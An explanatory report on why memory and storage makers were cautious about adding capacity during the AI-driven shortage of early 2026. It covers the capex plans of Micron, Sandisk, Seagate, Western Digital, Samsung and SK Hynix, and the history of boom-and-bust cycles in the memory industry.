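# Why memory and storage makers held back on new capacity in the 2026 AI shortage

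## What was in short supply in January 2026, and who makes it?

In January 2026, the makers of memory chips, flash storage and hard drives could not fill all their orders. Most of the extra demand came from companies building data centers for AI. Memory prices had risen by about half in the last quarter of 2025 and were climbing faster in the new year, while buyers of the largest hard drives faced waits of a year or more. The manufacturers, including Micron, Sandisk, Western Digital and Seagate, stood to profit but were wary of rushing to build new factories. They make different products, and the shortage took a different form for each product.

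### What an AI data center needs from each product

DRAM is the fast working memory in computers and phones. It holds whatever a processor is using and loses its contents without power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips mounted beside an AI processor so that data reach the processor much faster. NAND flash keeps data without power. Phones, memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs) use it, and SSDs have replaced hard drives in most laptops. Hard drives record data on spinning magnetic disks, which makes them slower but much cheaper than flash. Data centers buy high-capacity hard drives, called nearline drives, for data that must stay readily available.

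The GB300 NVL72, from the chip designer NVIDIA, is a rack-sized AI computer with 72 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, or about 20 terabytes for the rack. The rack's 36 general-purpose processors have another 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM that smartphone makers also buy. A typical phone has 8 gigabytes of memory, according to Mims's *Wall Street Journal* article *The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All*, so one rack has about as much memory as 4,600 phones. The difference in factory capacity used is even larger, because HBM takes up about three times as much capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

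The rack holds only the data in immediate use. Seagate's *Storage and compute* (2025) describes how data is stored in the rest of the building. Hard drives hold the raw training data, and networked SSDs provide a faster tier in front of them. During training, HBM and DRAM hold the active data, and SSDs inside the servers hold intermediate results. The system also saves snapshots of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. It might save one to an SSD every minute and soon overwrite it, and save one to a hard drive every five minutes and keep it almost indefinitely. When the finished model answers users, the system uses HBM, DRAM and the local SSDs, and stores output worth keeping on hard drives.

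Seagate and TrendForce's *AI Data Center Demand Revives HDD* (2026) agree that rarely used "cold" data belongs on nearline hard drives and frequently used data on SSDs. Seagate sells hard drives, so its description of them as the "backbone of AI" can be discounted, but TrendForce is a Taiwanese research firm whose price estimates much of the industry quotes. Data is divided this way because hard drives cost less. By Seagate's own analysis, which uses 2023 data, a terabyte on a hard drive costs a sixth as much as a terabyte on an SSD.

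### Who makes them

Very few companies make each of these products. The DRAM shares below come from TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), and the flash shares from its *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (2026). The three smaller flash shares are calculated from revenue. The HBM figure is an estimate by Counterpoint Research, another market tracker, reported in Lapedus's *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*.

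| Product | Date | Shares of the largest makers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, including HBM | Q4 2025 | Samsung 36%, SK Hynix 32%, Micron 22% | TrendForce |
| HBM alone | Q3 2025 | SK Hynix 57% | Lapedus |
| NAND flash | Q4 2025 | Samsung 28%, SK Group 22%, Kioxia 14%, Micron 13%, Sandisk 13% | TrendForce |
| Hard drives | July 2026 | Western Digital and Seagate over 40% each, Toshiba about 17% | TrendForce |

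Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Idaho-based Micron together took 90% of the world's DRAM revenue. The next largest maker is probably China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which had 5% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint. Taiwan's Nanya and Winbond sell mostly older types of DRAM, and Nanya's quarterly revenue of $970 million was a twentieth of Samsung's. The order among the top three shifts. By the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 39.4% of revenue and SK Hynix only 24.9%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Micron was close behind SK Hynix.

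In flash, the same three companies compete with Kioxia of Japan and Sandisk of California. Sandisk was Western Digital's flash business until the two companies separated on February 21, 2025, and Sandisk (2025) announced the start of trading in its own shares three days later. Western Digital kept the hard drive business. Because of the split, the two companies' older investment figures are not directly comparable with those for 2026.

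In practice, cloud companies have two main suppliers for the big hard drives they want. Toshiba matters less to data centers than its unit sales suggest. StorageNewsletter's *Total HDD Units Rise to 32 Million in 3Q24* puts Toshiba's share of all drives shipped in the third quarter of 2024 at 18.6%, but its drives held less on average, so it shipped only about 11% of the total storage capacity. Western Digital alone shipped 48% of the capacity.

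### How the industry measures spending and output

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on buildings and equipment. Capital intensity is capex as a share of revenue. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), delivered on December 17, 2025, give capex of $4.5 billion for the quarter on revenue of $13.6 billion, a capital intensity of 33%. In a boom, this ratio can fall because revenue rises, even if capex stays the same. Micron forecast revenue of $18.7 billion for the following quarter. At that revenue, spending another $4.5 billion would have lowered its capital intensity to 24%.

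Bit growth is the yearly increase in the total amount of memory or storage shipped. Micron expected the industry's shipments of both DRAM and NAND to grow by around 20% in 2026, and its own by about the same. Revenue can also grow because prices rise. In the quarter Micron was reporting, its DRAM revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter, nearly all of it from higher prices, while bit shipments rose only slightly.

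Most of the prices in news about the industry are contract prices, which makers and large buyers negotiate, usually each quarter. The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery, and it moves faster. NAND Research's *Call Notes* (2025) recorded a jump of almost 20% in a single week of December for one common type of flash wafer. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once.)

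A chipmaker has two basic ways to produce more bits. It can process more wafers by building or extending a factory, which means adding cleanroom, the dust-free space where chips are made. Or it can get more bits from each wafer by moving existing production lines to a newer process with smaller features. Micron named its latest DRAM process, 1-gamma, and its latest flash process, G9, as the primary drivers of its expected growth in 2026. The first of its new Idaho factories was not due to produce wafers until mid-2027. Hard-drive makers can similarly assemble more drives or fit more data on each disk. Seagate, for example, has drives that record over 3 terabytes per disk and is testing successors that record 4 and 5.

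So a company can build nothing new and still ship a fifth more every year. Reports that a maker was "not adding capacity" often leave out this growth, so they can overstate how restrained the company was.

### The shortage as it stood in January 2026

TrendForce sharply raised its first-quarter price forecasts within a month. On January 5, its *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) predicted that contract prices would rise 55–60% from the previous quarter for conventional DRAM, meaning all DRAM except HBM, and 33–38% for NAND flash. On February 2, its *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised those forecasts to 90–95% and 55–60%, and predicted that PC DRAM prices would at least double.

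Conventional DRAM prices had already risen 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025. With that rise included, the February forecast implied that DRAM prices would nearly triple over two quarters. In mid-January, Mims quoted a lower projection from Counterpoint, that memory prices would rise a further 40–50% by the end of March.

It is less clear how much demand went unmet. In *Memory loss*, a late-December American public-radio report from WYSU, TrendForce analyst Avril Wu put demand for memory chips at 10% above supply. Figures for individual sellers suggest a much larger shortfall. According to NAND Research, Samsung was filling only about 70% of its DRAM orders, and Micron could meet between half and two-thirds of the demand from several key customers.

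These figures can all be right, because buyers may order more than they need. A buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more. TrendForce noted that SSD buyers were stockpiling, and that DRAM suppliers had to work out their customers' "actual demand" before dividing up what they had. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*, published in December 2025 after interviews with almost 40 people, found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had asked Micron in October for as much as it could deliver, whatever the price. Wu's 10% is one firm's estimate, but it is a better guide to the physical gap than the share of orders that went unfilled. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to build a factory that will run for many years.

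DRAM suppliers had little stock to cover even a small shortfall. Their inventories fell from 13–17 weeks of supply in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks by October 2025, according to TrendForce figures cited by Reuters. The Star's *AI boom deepens global memory crunch* (2026) reported on January 20 that SK Hynix had already sold its entire 2026 output. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM supply and expected the industry to stay "substantially short" of demand for the foreseeable future. Its head of operations, Manish Bhatia, called the shortage "really unprecedented" in Bloomberg's *Micron Says AI-Driven Memory Crunch Is ‘Unprecedented’* (2026).

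The shortage also spread from one product to the next. As makers switched production lines to HBM, they had less ordinary DRAM to sell to other buyers. DRAM then became so profitable that companies making both DRAM and flash converted some flash lines to DRAM, TrendForce found, although flash orders already far exceeded what the factories could produce. Customers who could not get hard drives bought SSDs instead, which further increased demand for flash.

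Hard drives were also scarce, but buyers faced long waits rather than the steep price increases seen in DRAM. TrendForce had estimated in September 2025, in a release that I-Connect007 carried, that the wait for a nearline drive had grown from a few weeks to more than 52 weeks. By late January Seagate had allocated all its nearline capacity through the end of 2026 and was about to start taking orders for the first half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Seagate Q3 Guidance Tops Estimates, Nearline HDD Capacity Fully Booked Through 2026* (2026). Western Digital's price per terabyte rose only 2–3% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Futurum's *Western Digital Q2 FY 2026 Results Beat on Cloud HDD Demand*, while DRAM prices rose by almost half.

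### Who paid

The cloud companies paid the new prices and kept buying. Many large technology firms also buy memory far in advance, which guarantees their supply and fixes the price. Mims cited a TrendForce estimate that data centers would take more than 70% of the high-end memory chips made in 2026. (CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from a Washington think tank, gives roughly 70% of *all* memory output, a considerably stronger claim.)

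That left the makers of phones, PCs, game consoles and televisions, whose profit margins are thin, to compete for what remained. A Realme executive told Reuters that the phone maker might have to raise its prices in India by 20–30% by June. Oppo, another Chinese phone brand, cut its 2026 shipment forecast by as much as 20%, according to The Star. NAND Research noted that Dell was raising PC prices by 15–20% and manufacturers were halving the storage in some standard models, from 512 to 256 gigabytes. In the research firm IDC's worst-case scenario, phone sales would fall 5% in 2026 and PC sales nearly 9%.

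Makers of car electronics and telecom equipment often depend on older types of memory, which the big suppliers were dropping in favor of more profitable ones. MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, told Mims that such customers should "buy a plane ticket" and secure an allocation in person.

Shoppers in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, paid around 17,000 yen for a 32-gigabyte set of PC memory in mid-October 2025. In December, Reuters reported that the price was over 47,000 yen and that one shop was limiting each customer to a total of eight memory and storage products.

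## What did the January 2026 reporting say, and did the companies' plans match it?

In a *Wall Street Journal* column on January 11, 2026, Dan Gallagher argued that Micron, Sandisk, Western Digital and Seagate had good reasons not to rush to add capacity. The column describes Sandisk and the two hard-drive makers well but is wrong about Micron, which had already announced a very large increase in spending.

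### The column's argument

The column began with the industry's history. Memory prices had swung widely, and the makers had operating losses as recently as 2023. Investors had since rewarded tight supply with higher share prices, and the companies' plans for new capacity were cautious.

The column forecast that spending by the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers, would rise about 28%, from $407 billion in 2025 to $523 billion in 2026, so a lack of demand was not what held the memory and storage makers back. Sandisk's capex was set to rise 18% while its revenue rose 44%. Its capital intensity, the share of revenue spent on buildings and equipment, would therefore fall by about 18% (1.18 / 1.44 ≈ 0.82). Seagate was raising its capex, but only enough to keep it near 4% of revenue.

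Part of that fall would come from rising prices rather than caution. Sandisk forecast that in the last quarter of 2025 its prices would rise by a double-digit percentage and its bit shipments by only a mid-single-digit percentage. Still, Sandisk was spending its windfall on factories far more slowly than the money was coming in.

Earlier reporting supports the claim about share prices. Five days before the column, *Memory Stocks Surge as Shortage Expected to Worsen* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that Sandisk had jumped 25% in a single day, Western Digital 17%, Seagate 14% and Micron 8.7%. The day before, TrendForce had forecast steep increases in flash prices. Western Digital, Micron and Seagate had also been among the top gainers in the S&P 500 in 2025.

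These jumps show that investors liked the shortage. A single day's trading can't show whether they would have punished a company for adding capacity, but two sources hint that they might have. On Western Digital's call of October 30, C.J. Muse of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald described part of the industry's appeal as "an oligopoly acting very rationally with supply", according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported in March that Micron had raised its spending plan again, to more than $25 billion.

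### Sandisk and the three-month customer

In Sandisk's *SNDK Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in November 2025, two months before the column, chief financial officer Luis Visoso said the capex plans for the fiscal year were unchanged. The plans were based on the assumption that demand for bits would grow by a mid-to-high-teens percentage each year over the long term. Chief executive David Goeckeler acknowledged that demand was already growing faster than that.

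A Goldman Sachs analyst asked what would persuade Sandisk to add wafer capacity. Goeckeler replied that the company was "not at the phase of talking about additional capital". Sandisk was spending heavily to move its existing lines to BiCS8, its newest, denser generation of flash. BiCS8 made up 15% of the bits Sandisk shipped that quarter, and the company expected it to make up most of its production by the end of the fiscal year. Before adding wafers, Goeckeler wanted evidence that demand would last many years, beyond a strong year or two.

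In December Goeckeler complained that buyers would commit for only three months at a time. Quartr's *Sandisk (SNDK) UBS’s 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference summary* (2025) reports that Sandisk judged its investments by their returns over ten years. A customer could leave at the end of a quarterly contract, while Sandisk would still own its share of the factory. Goeckeler proposed that buyers sign longer agreements, after which supply could grow faster.

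This was both an explanation and a negotiating position, since Sandisk stood to gain from longer commitments. It was also becoming less true when Goeckeler said it. On the November call, he had described deals that fixed both volume and price through the first half of 2026. Data center customers were also telling Sandisk how much they expected to need through 2027, though these forecasts were not orders and customers could revise them without penalty. TrendForce later reported that Sandisk had signed and closed one long-term agreement. In the same report, TrendForce cited *Barron's* for the expectation that new capacity from Sandisk and rivals such as Micron would not arrive until 2027 or 2028.

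Sandisk's caution also predated the AI shortage. Quartr's *Sandisk (SNDK) Barclays 23rd Annual Global Technology Conference summary* (2025) traces the industry's lower investment, and its shift to planning for mid-teens growth, to the 2023 downturn. Visoso told analysts that Sandisk aimed to keep its market share: "We're not here to disrupt the market".

Sandisk's gross capex in the July–September quarter was $387 million, or 16.8% of revenue, but its net cash cost was $40 million, less than 2% of revenue. It spent $50 million of the gross figure on its own assembly operations and offices. The other $337 million went through Flash Ventures, its manufacturing joint venture with Kioxia. Depreciation payments already included in Sandisk's production costs provided $107 million for the venture, and outside sources, mainly subsidies and equipment leases, provided another $240 million. Together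 these exceeded the venture's capex by $10 million, which Sandisk received back. Gross capex is a better guide than the net figure to how much new equipment was going into the factories.

### The hard-drive makers

Western Digital was blunter than Sandisk. Its chief executive, Irving Tan, ended his answer to Muse's question by saying, "We are not adding any unit capacity to our portfolio right now." In the July–September quarter, the company spent $73 million on capex, or 2.6% of its revenue, and more than seven times as much, $553 million, on share buybacks.

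Western Digital already had firmer commitments than Sandisk. Its seven largest customers had placed purchase orders through the first half of 2026, and five of them had ordered for the whole year. One of its largest cloud customers had signed an agreement covering all of 2027. So a lack of orders beyond the next quarter cannot explain why Western Digital declined to build, although one or two years of orders might still not be enough to pay for a factory.

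Seagate took the same position. In Seagate's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Dave Mosley told analysts the company was "not really adding unit capacity" and would supply more storage through denser drives. It expected capex for the fiscal year to stay within its target range of 4–6% of revenue. Seagate's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on January 27, confirmed the plan after the column appeared. Capex in the latest quarter was $116 million, about 4% of revenue. Seagate had shipped 190 exabytes of storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes), 26% more than a year earlier, while keeping its capacity to make drives roughly flat.

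The column called Seagate's planned increase substantial, which may be fair in percentage terms. Seagate's revenue was growing by more than 20% a year, and a company that holds capex at a fixed share of revenue has to raise it at the same pace. But the sums were tiny by the standards of chipmaking, since Micron, at $20 billion a year, would spend as much as Seagate's quarterly capex in a little over two days.

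| Company | Quarter | Capex | Share of revenue | Plan for capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Sept.–Nov. 2025 | $4.5 billion | 33% | New factories and denser chips | Micron |
| Sandisk | July–Sept. 2025 | $387 million (gross) | 17% | Denser chips, no added wafers | Sandisk |
| Seagate | July–Sept. 2025 | $105 million | 4% | Denser drives, no added units | Seagate |
| Western Digital | July–Sept. 2025 | $73 million | 3% | Denser drives, no added units | *Earnings call transcript* |

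### Where the column was wrong about Micron

According to the column, only Seagate was planning a substantial increase in capex. Micron's releases contradict this. Its *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025) gives capex of $13.8 billion for the fiscal year that ended in August 2025, after deducting $2 billion of government incentives, up from $8.1 billion the year before. In September, Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) set a baseline of about $4.5 billion a quarter for fiscal 2026, or about $18 billion for the year. On December 17, Micron raised the plan to about $20 billion.

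That was 45% more than in fiscal 2025, and Micron had announced it more than three weeks before the column appeared. The increase alone, $6.2 billion, was about 13 times what Seagate was spending in a year.

Measuring capex as a share of revenue supports the column's argument for Micron but not for Seagate. Micron's capex was 37% of its revenue in fiscal 2025. If quarterly revenue merely stayed at the $18.7 billion that Micron forecast for its second fiscal quarter, fiscal 2026 revenue would be about $70 billion, and capex of $20 billion would be 29% of it. Micron's capital intensity would then fall by more than a fifth, a steeper drop than Sandisk's 18%. But Seagate's "substantial" increase would only keep its capex near 4% of revenue, so the column's claim fails on this measure too.

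Micron was also bringing forward equipment orders, speeding up installation and starting its first Idaho factory a few months earlier than planned. Yet it promised investors in September that it would "exercise supply discipline", and in December that it would stay "disciplined" with its capex. Seagate promised "capital discipline", with capex at 4% of revenue. We can therefore infer little from the word "discipline" about how much a company intended to build.

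### Why higher spending did not close the gap

Micron planned to spend 45% more but expected its bit shipments to grow by only about 20% in 2026, no faster than the industry's.

Much of the money was for production in later years. Micron was due to start building a second Idaho factory in 2026 and have it running by the end of 2028. It planned to break ground in New York in early 2026, for chips that would arrive in 2030 or later. Its HBM assembly plant in Singapore would begin to contribute meaningfully to supply in 2027. Micron also expected to spend more of its $20 billion in the second half of the fiscal year, from March to August 2026, than in the first, which left little time for equipment bought then to add to that year's output.

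Micron intended the $2 billion it added to its investment plans in December mainly for HBM, along with its newest DRAM process. Each bit of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so a factory that moves a tenth of its wafers to HBM loses about 7% of its bits. To ship 20% more bits than before from the same number of wafers, it would have to raise its output per wafer by about 29%. Micron can therefore invest heavily, sell a more valuable mix of products and still leave PC and phone makers short of memory.

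The money also bought less than before. In September, Micron listed higher costs and longer waits for new wafer capacity among the factors that would limit DRAM supply in 2026. It also expected demand for older types of DRAM to keep some older production lines in use, slowing the move to denser chips.

Meanwhile demand kept rising. In the three months before its November call, Sandisk raised its forecast for 2026 growth in data center flash demand from around 25% to around 45%, faster than any factory plan can change. PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky-high DRAM prices could run past 2028* cites a TrendForce forecast that memory supply would grow by 23% in 2026 and demand by 35%. If supply and demand had been equal in 2025, demand would end up about 10% above supply (1.35 / 1.23 is 1.10), the same gap that TrendForce's Avril Wu described in December. Supply would still have grown by almost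 a quarter that year, so it is hard to say that memory makers were refusing to produce.

### What Samsung and SK Hynix told investors

The column focused on four companies, but the decisions of the two largest memory makers, both Korean, mattered more for the total supply of DRAM. Both promised to spend more in 2026 but still expected to fall short of demand.

SK Hynix was already "virtually sold out" through 2026 when it reported its results on October 29, 2025, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-Hyun, told analysts that capital spending would rise in 2026 while the company maintained "CapEx discipline" (Alpha Spread, *Q3-2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). SK Hynix had opened the cleanroom of its new M15X factory ahead of schedule and begun installing equipment. TrendForce's *SK hynix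 Posts Record 3Q Profit* (2025) puts the investment in that factory at more than 20 trillion won, or about $14 billion.

SK Hynix aimed to keep its capital spending at around a mid-30s percentage of sales, averaged over three years. Under such a rule, spending rises in a boom but lags behind sales, because the average still includes leaner years. In late November the company told investors that it would spend about 30% of its 2026 revenue, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025), which cites a report in the Korean newspaper *Hankyung*. If revenue stayed at the latest quarter's level, that would be about 29 trillion won ($20 billion) a year, close to Micron's plan. The company also intended to convert about half of its ordinary DRAM capacity to its newest process, and warned that even this would not end the shortage.

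On the October call, a Bank of America analyst asked whether this boom would end in a downturn, as earlier ones had. An SK Hynix executive answered that AI had spread demand over a much wider range of uses than in the 2017–2018 boom, and that the growing share of HBM limited how fast supply could rise. HBM does limit supply growth, because it uses more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. The point about demand is a forecast by a company with an interest in protecting its record profits. Despite that forecast, SK Hynix kept its spending rule.

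Samsung's statements were more mixed. On October 30 it said it would sharply increase capital spending in 2026, according to The Star's *Samsung beefs up advanced chip output after memory chip sales hit record* (2025). Kim Jaejune, an executive in its memory business, expected demand to exceed supply even after the expansion. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics* quoted the company as promising an "aggressive investment stance" in memory. Yet at an investor presentation less than four weeks later, Samsung reportedly put long-term profitability ahead of rapid expansion. PC Gamer quoted a Samsung representative as promising to "minimize the risk of oversupply".

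The October statements deserve more weight because Samsung made them publicly to analysts, while the November remarks came from a closed investor meeting and reached English readers through *Hankyung* and a translation. But the two positions are compatible if most of the money goes into existing factories. Samsung's *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026) reports that the chip division spent 47.5 trillion won (about $33 billion) on capex in 2025 to move to advanced processes and upgrade current lines. The division also makes processors and other chips, so this figure is not for memory alone. For 2026, Samsung (2025) planned to expand capacity on its newest DRAM process to meet demand for HBM4, the next generation of HBM.

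The Korean companies were also reluctant to sign long contracts, so Goeckeler's complaint about buyers who would not commit does not describe the whole market. According to TrendForce's account of the *Hankyung* report, phone makers were asking Samsung for multi-year DRAM agreements, but Samsung was reluctant to tie up large volumes while prices were climbing. SK Hynix expected prices to rise for several years and was relying on short-term contracts.

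## Why does the memory business swing between boom and bust?

The memory market has swung between shortage and glut for decades. When prices are high, several companies build factories at about the same time. The factories open years later, often after demand has weakened, and prices fall below the cost of production. In the most recent bust, in 2022 and 2023, the five largest makers of DRAM and flash together lost roughly $25 billion, and within three years they had to decide how much to build for AI.

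### Why memory prices swing so widely

Each type of memory chip follows a common standard, so a PC maker can usually swap one company's chips for another's, and chipmakers compete mainly on price. Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, describes the DRAM business as a race to cut the cost of each bit. A 4-megabit chip sold for about $40 when volume production began and for about $2 four years later. A company whose costs did not fall as fast had to leave the business, as Intel did in the 1980s.

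A chipmaker pays for its building and equipment before it sells anything, so when it decides whether to keep a plant running, the only costs that matter are the cash it spends on materials, power and wages. Suppose a chip costs 80 to make, with 50 for its share of the factory and 30 in cash costs. If the price falls to 60, the maker loses 20 on every chip, but it would lose 50 per chip if it stopped production. Makers therefore keep processing wafers as long as the price covers their cash costs, as Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) explain in *Memory Mania*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

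Kioxia was in this position in the year to March 2024. Kioxia's *FY2023 ended March 31, 2024 Financial Results* (2024) show an operating loss of ¥252.7 billion. The company's costs included ¥346.1 billion of depreciation and amortization, the yearly charge for equipment and other assets it already owned. Before that charge, it earned ¥93.4 billion. Closing the plants would have lost Kioxia those earnings without recovering what it had paid for the equipment.

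Buyers cannot cut back much when prices rise. A phone needs memory to work, and its designers settled the amount long before it went on sale. A cloud company that has paid for AI processors will not leave them idle to save money on DRAM. Demand is more flexible over several years, because manufacturers put more memory into each device when memory is cheap. Patel and colleagues call memory demand elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price, though they add that this is much debated. The shortage in early 2026 suggests that demand is very inelastic over a few months. TrendForce's Avril Wu had estimated that demand was only 10% above supply, yet the firm's forecasts implied that conventional DRAM prices would nearly triple in two quarters.

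Supply is slow to change in either direction. A new factory takes years to build and longer to reach full output. Cuts take time too. When SK Hynix announced in October 2022 that it would slash investment, Wi Minbok, an analyst at Daishin Securities, expected output to take about six months to fall, according to a Reuters report carried by Yole Group. Makers also keep moving to denser processes during a slump, because a company that stops will soon have higher costs than its rivals. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung's newest DRAM process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than its process from two generations earlier. Output can therefore keep rising well after prices start to fall.

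### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, makers sell 100 units of memory at a price of 100, and each extra unit of output lowers the price by 2. Demand then jumps. Output cannot change yet, so the price rises to 150. The makers order 0.4 units of new capacity for each point of the price rise, or 20 units in all, which later brings output to 120.

| Stage | Output | Price | Industry revenue |
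|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Shortage | 100 | 150 | 15,000 |
| New factories open and demand holds | 120 | 110 | 13,200 |
| New factories open and demand returns to its old level | 120 | 60 | 7,200 |

If demand holds, the extra 20 units bring the price down by 40, to 110, which is still above where it started. If demand returns to its old level, the price falls to 60, and the industry sells 20% more memory for 28% less money than before the boom. The makers had to order the new factories during the shortage, before they could know whether demand would hold.

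A price of 60 will not by itself remove the surplus. At the costs assumed earlier, makers lose 20 on every chip but would lose more by idling their plants, so output stays at 120. The price returns to 100 only when demand has regained 40 of the 50 points it lost.

Economists have studied this kind of delayed response since 1930, mainly in farming. Umberto Ricci in Italy, Jan Tinbergen in the Netherlands and Henry Schultz in the United States apparently worked out the explanation independently that year, according to *Cobweb theory market stability and price expectations*, a history of the idea. A farmer decides how much to plant based on this year's price but sells the crop at next year's price. On a graph of supply and demand, the successive prices and quantities trace a path that looks like a cobweb.

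*The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) describes swings that shrink, stay the same size or grow. In the example above, they shrink. If demand stays at its new, higher level and makers reset their output each period by the same rule, the price goes from 150 to 110, 142 and 116, and eventually settles near 128. Each swing is 80% as large as the one before, because a one-point rise in price leads makers to add 0.4 units of capacity, and each unit lowers the price by 2 points, for a total fall of 0.8 points. If makers added 0.5 units per point, the swings would stay the same size, and with any stronger response they would grow.

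Memory differs from crops in two ways. Farmers can plant less next season, but a chipmaker cannot cheaply undo a factory, so a glut of memory tends to persist. Chipmakers also do not simply assume that today's price will last. The history of cobweb theory describes how economists replaced that assumption with models in which producers learn from their mistakes or make the best forecast they can. Sandisk showed foresight that the original theory leaves out when it demanded longer commitments before it would add wafers.

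Foresight does not prevent cycles if demand is hard to predict. A chapter from the US National Academies on the economics of chipmaking attributes many bursts of demand to new technologies, citing conversations with people in the industry. The PC boom of the early 1990s, for example, created exceptional demand for memory for about three years. Ezekiel also warned that the cobweb model did not explain all commodity cycles. In memory, it explains why a boom can produce too many factories, while unexpected changes in demand explain much of the timing and depth of the busts.

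### How buyers' orders mislead the makers

Over-ordering during a shortage can lead to more over-ordering. A company that needs 100 chips and expects to receive 70% of what it orders may ask for 143. If its competitors do the same, the makers can fill an even smaller share of each order, which gives every buyer a reason to ask for more. Some buyers place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the remaining orders when one supplier delivers.

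During the pandemic, device makers, hyperscalers and distributors double- and triple-ordered, and some placed years' worth of orders at once, according to Patel and colleagues. PC and server sales were rising, so some of the orders reflected real demand, but suppliers found it increasingly difficult to tell how many were driven by panic.

Even buyers who take every chip they order can cause a slump. Suppose a phone maker normally keeps four weeks of memory in stock and decides during a shortage to keep eight. Over the next half-year it buys 30 weeks' worth of chips while using 26. Once it feels safe, it goes back to four weeks of stock and buys only 22 weeks' worth over the following half-year. Its purchases fall by 27%, although it makes the same number of phones in both periods.

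Buyers are likely to run down their stocks when new factories open and chips become easier to get. A maker that sizes a factory by its orders during a shortage can therefore build too much, even if its customers' businesses are healthy.

### From the Windows boom to the failures of Qimonda and Elpida

About 20 companies were making DRAM in significant quantities in the mid-1990s. Windows had raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8, and the leading makers' gross margins rose well above 50%. Patel and colleagues count roughly 50 plans for new chip factories announced in 1995 and 1996. As those two years went on, the shortage turned into a surplus, and prices fell by more than 60%.

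The next bust followed the dot-com boom. Worldwide DRAM sales fell by more than half in 2001, even though several makers had been fixing prices, as they later admitted in court. Toshiba, which had once led the market, stopped making ordinary DRAM and sold its Virginia factory to Micron.

The bust that began in 2007 followed a shortage in 2006. PC makers had underestimated how much DRAM they would need, and Samsung had moved some DRAM production to flash, partly to supply Apple's iPod Nano. Prices rose, and every DRAM maker earned unusually high profits. Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, which the industry expected to at least double the memory in each PC. DRAM makers expanded to meet that demand, but many people put off switching to Vista, and by April 2007 contract prices had fallen close to the DRAM makers' cash costs.

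Most makers kept to their investment plans anyway. The press called it a chicken game, after the contest in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Lee gives several reasons why they kept investing. Larger factories and newer processes lowered the cost of each chip, so companies expected to become less competitive if they stopped. Samsung's rivals had formed alliances to match its size, and Elpida of Japan had announced plans to overtake Samsung after 2010. Taiwanese lenders and investors had put about $25 billion into local DRAM makers. Samsung defended its position by producing 31% more DRAM in the second quarter of 2007 than a year earlier.

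Lee writes at one point that the makers should have known such a buildup would end badly, and at another that no one foresaw how their choices would combine. The two claims can be reconciled if each company expected a glut but could not stop it alone. A small maker that cut output would have lost sales and barely affected the price.

The financial crisis then froze demand. The price of one common DRAM chip fell by 75% in 2008, from a high of $2.29 to $0.58. The industry lost $8 billion in the first three quarters of that year. Taiwanese makers accounted for 42% of the industry's losses across 2007 and 2008 and had to cut production the most.

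| Company | Share of DRAM capacity in use, March 2009 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | 100% | Lee |
| Samsung | 89% | Lee |
| Elpida | 87% | Lee |
| Hynix | 71% | Lee |
| Nanya | 40% | Lee |
| Powerchip | 23% | Lee |
| ProMOS | 15% | Lee |

The Taiwanese company Powerchip earned an operating margin of 43% at the end of 2006, the highest in the industry. It invested the profits in new plants, and a little over two years later it was using less than a quarter of its capacity. Its managers could not have judged from the high profits of the boom whether they would need the new plants.

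Qimonda, a German maker, filed for bankruptcy on January 23, 2009. Elpida survived for three more years with money from the Japanese government and a group of banks. The slump eased in the second half of 2009 as demand for smartphones and servers grew, but prices soon fell again. The contract price of one common DRAM product dropped by about 46% between the first half of 2010 and that November, according to Patel and colleagues. Makers were still moving to denser processes while PC sales weakened, and the surplus lasted until 2012. Elpida filed for bankruptcy protection that February with $5.6 billion of debt, and Micron completed its purchase of the company in 2013.

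The next cycle was milder for the surviving DRAM makers. Cloud companies' spending on servers drove a boom in 2017 and 2018, but the makers then added capacity just as those companies slowed their purchases. SK Hynix's annual operating profit fell from 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion won in 2019. Samsung's chip division also stayed profitable. Its first quarterly loss since 2009 came in early 2023, according to DW's *Samsung records lowest quarterly profit in 14 years* (2023).

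### The bust of 2022 and 2023

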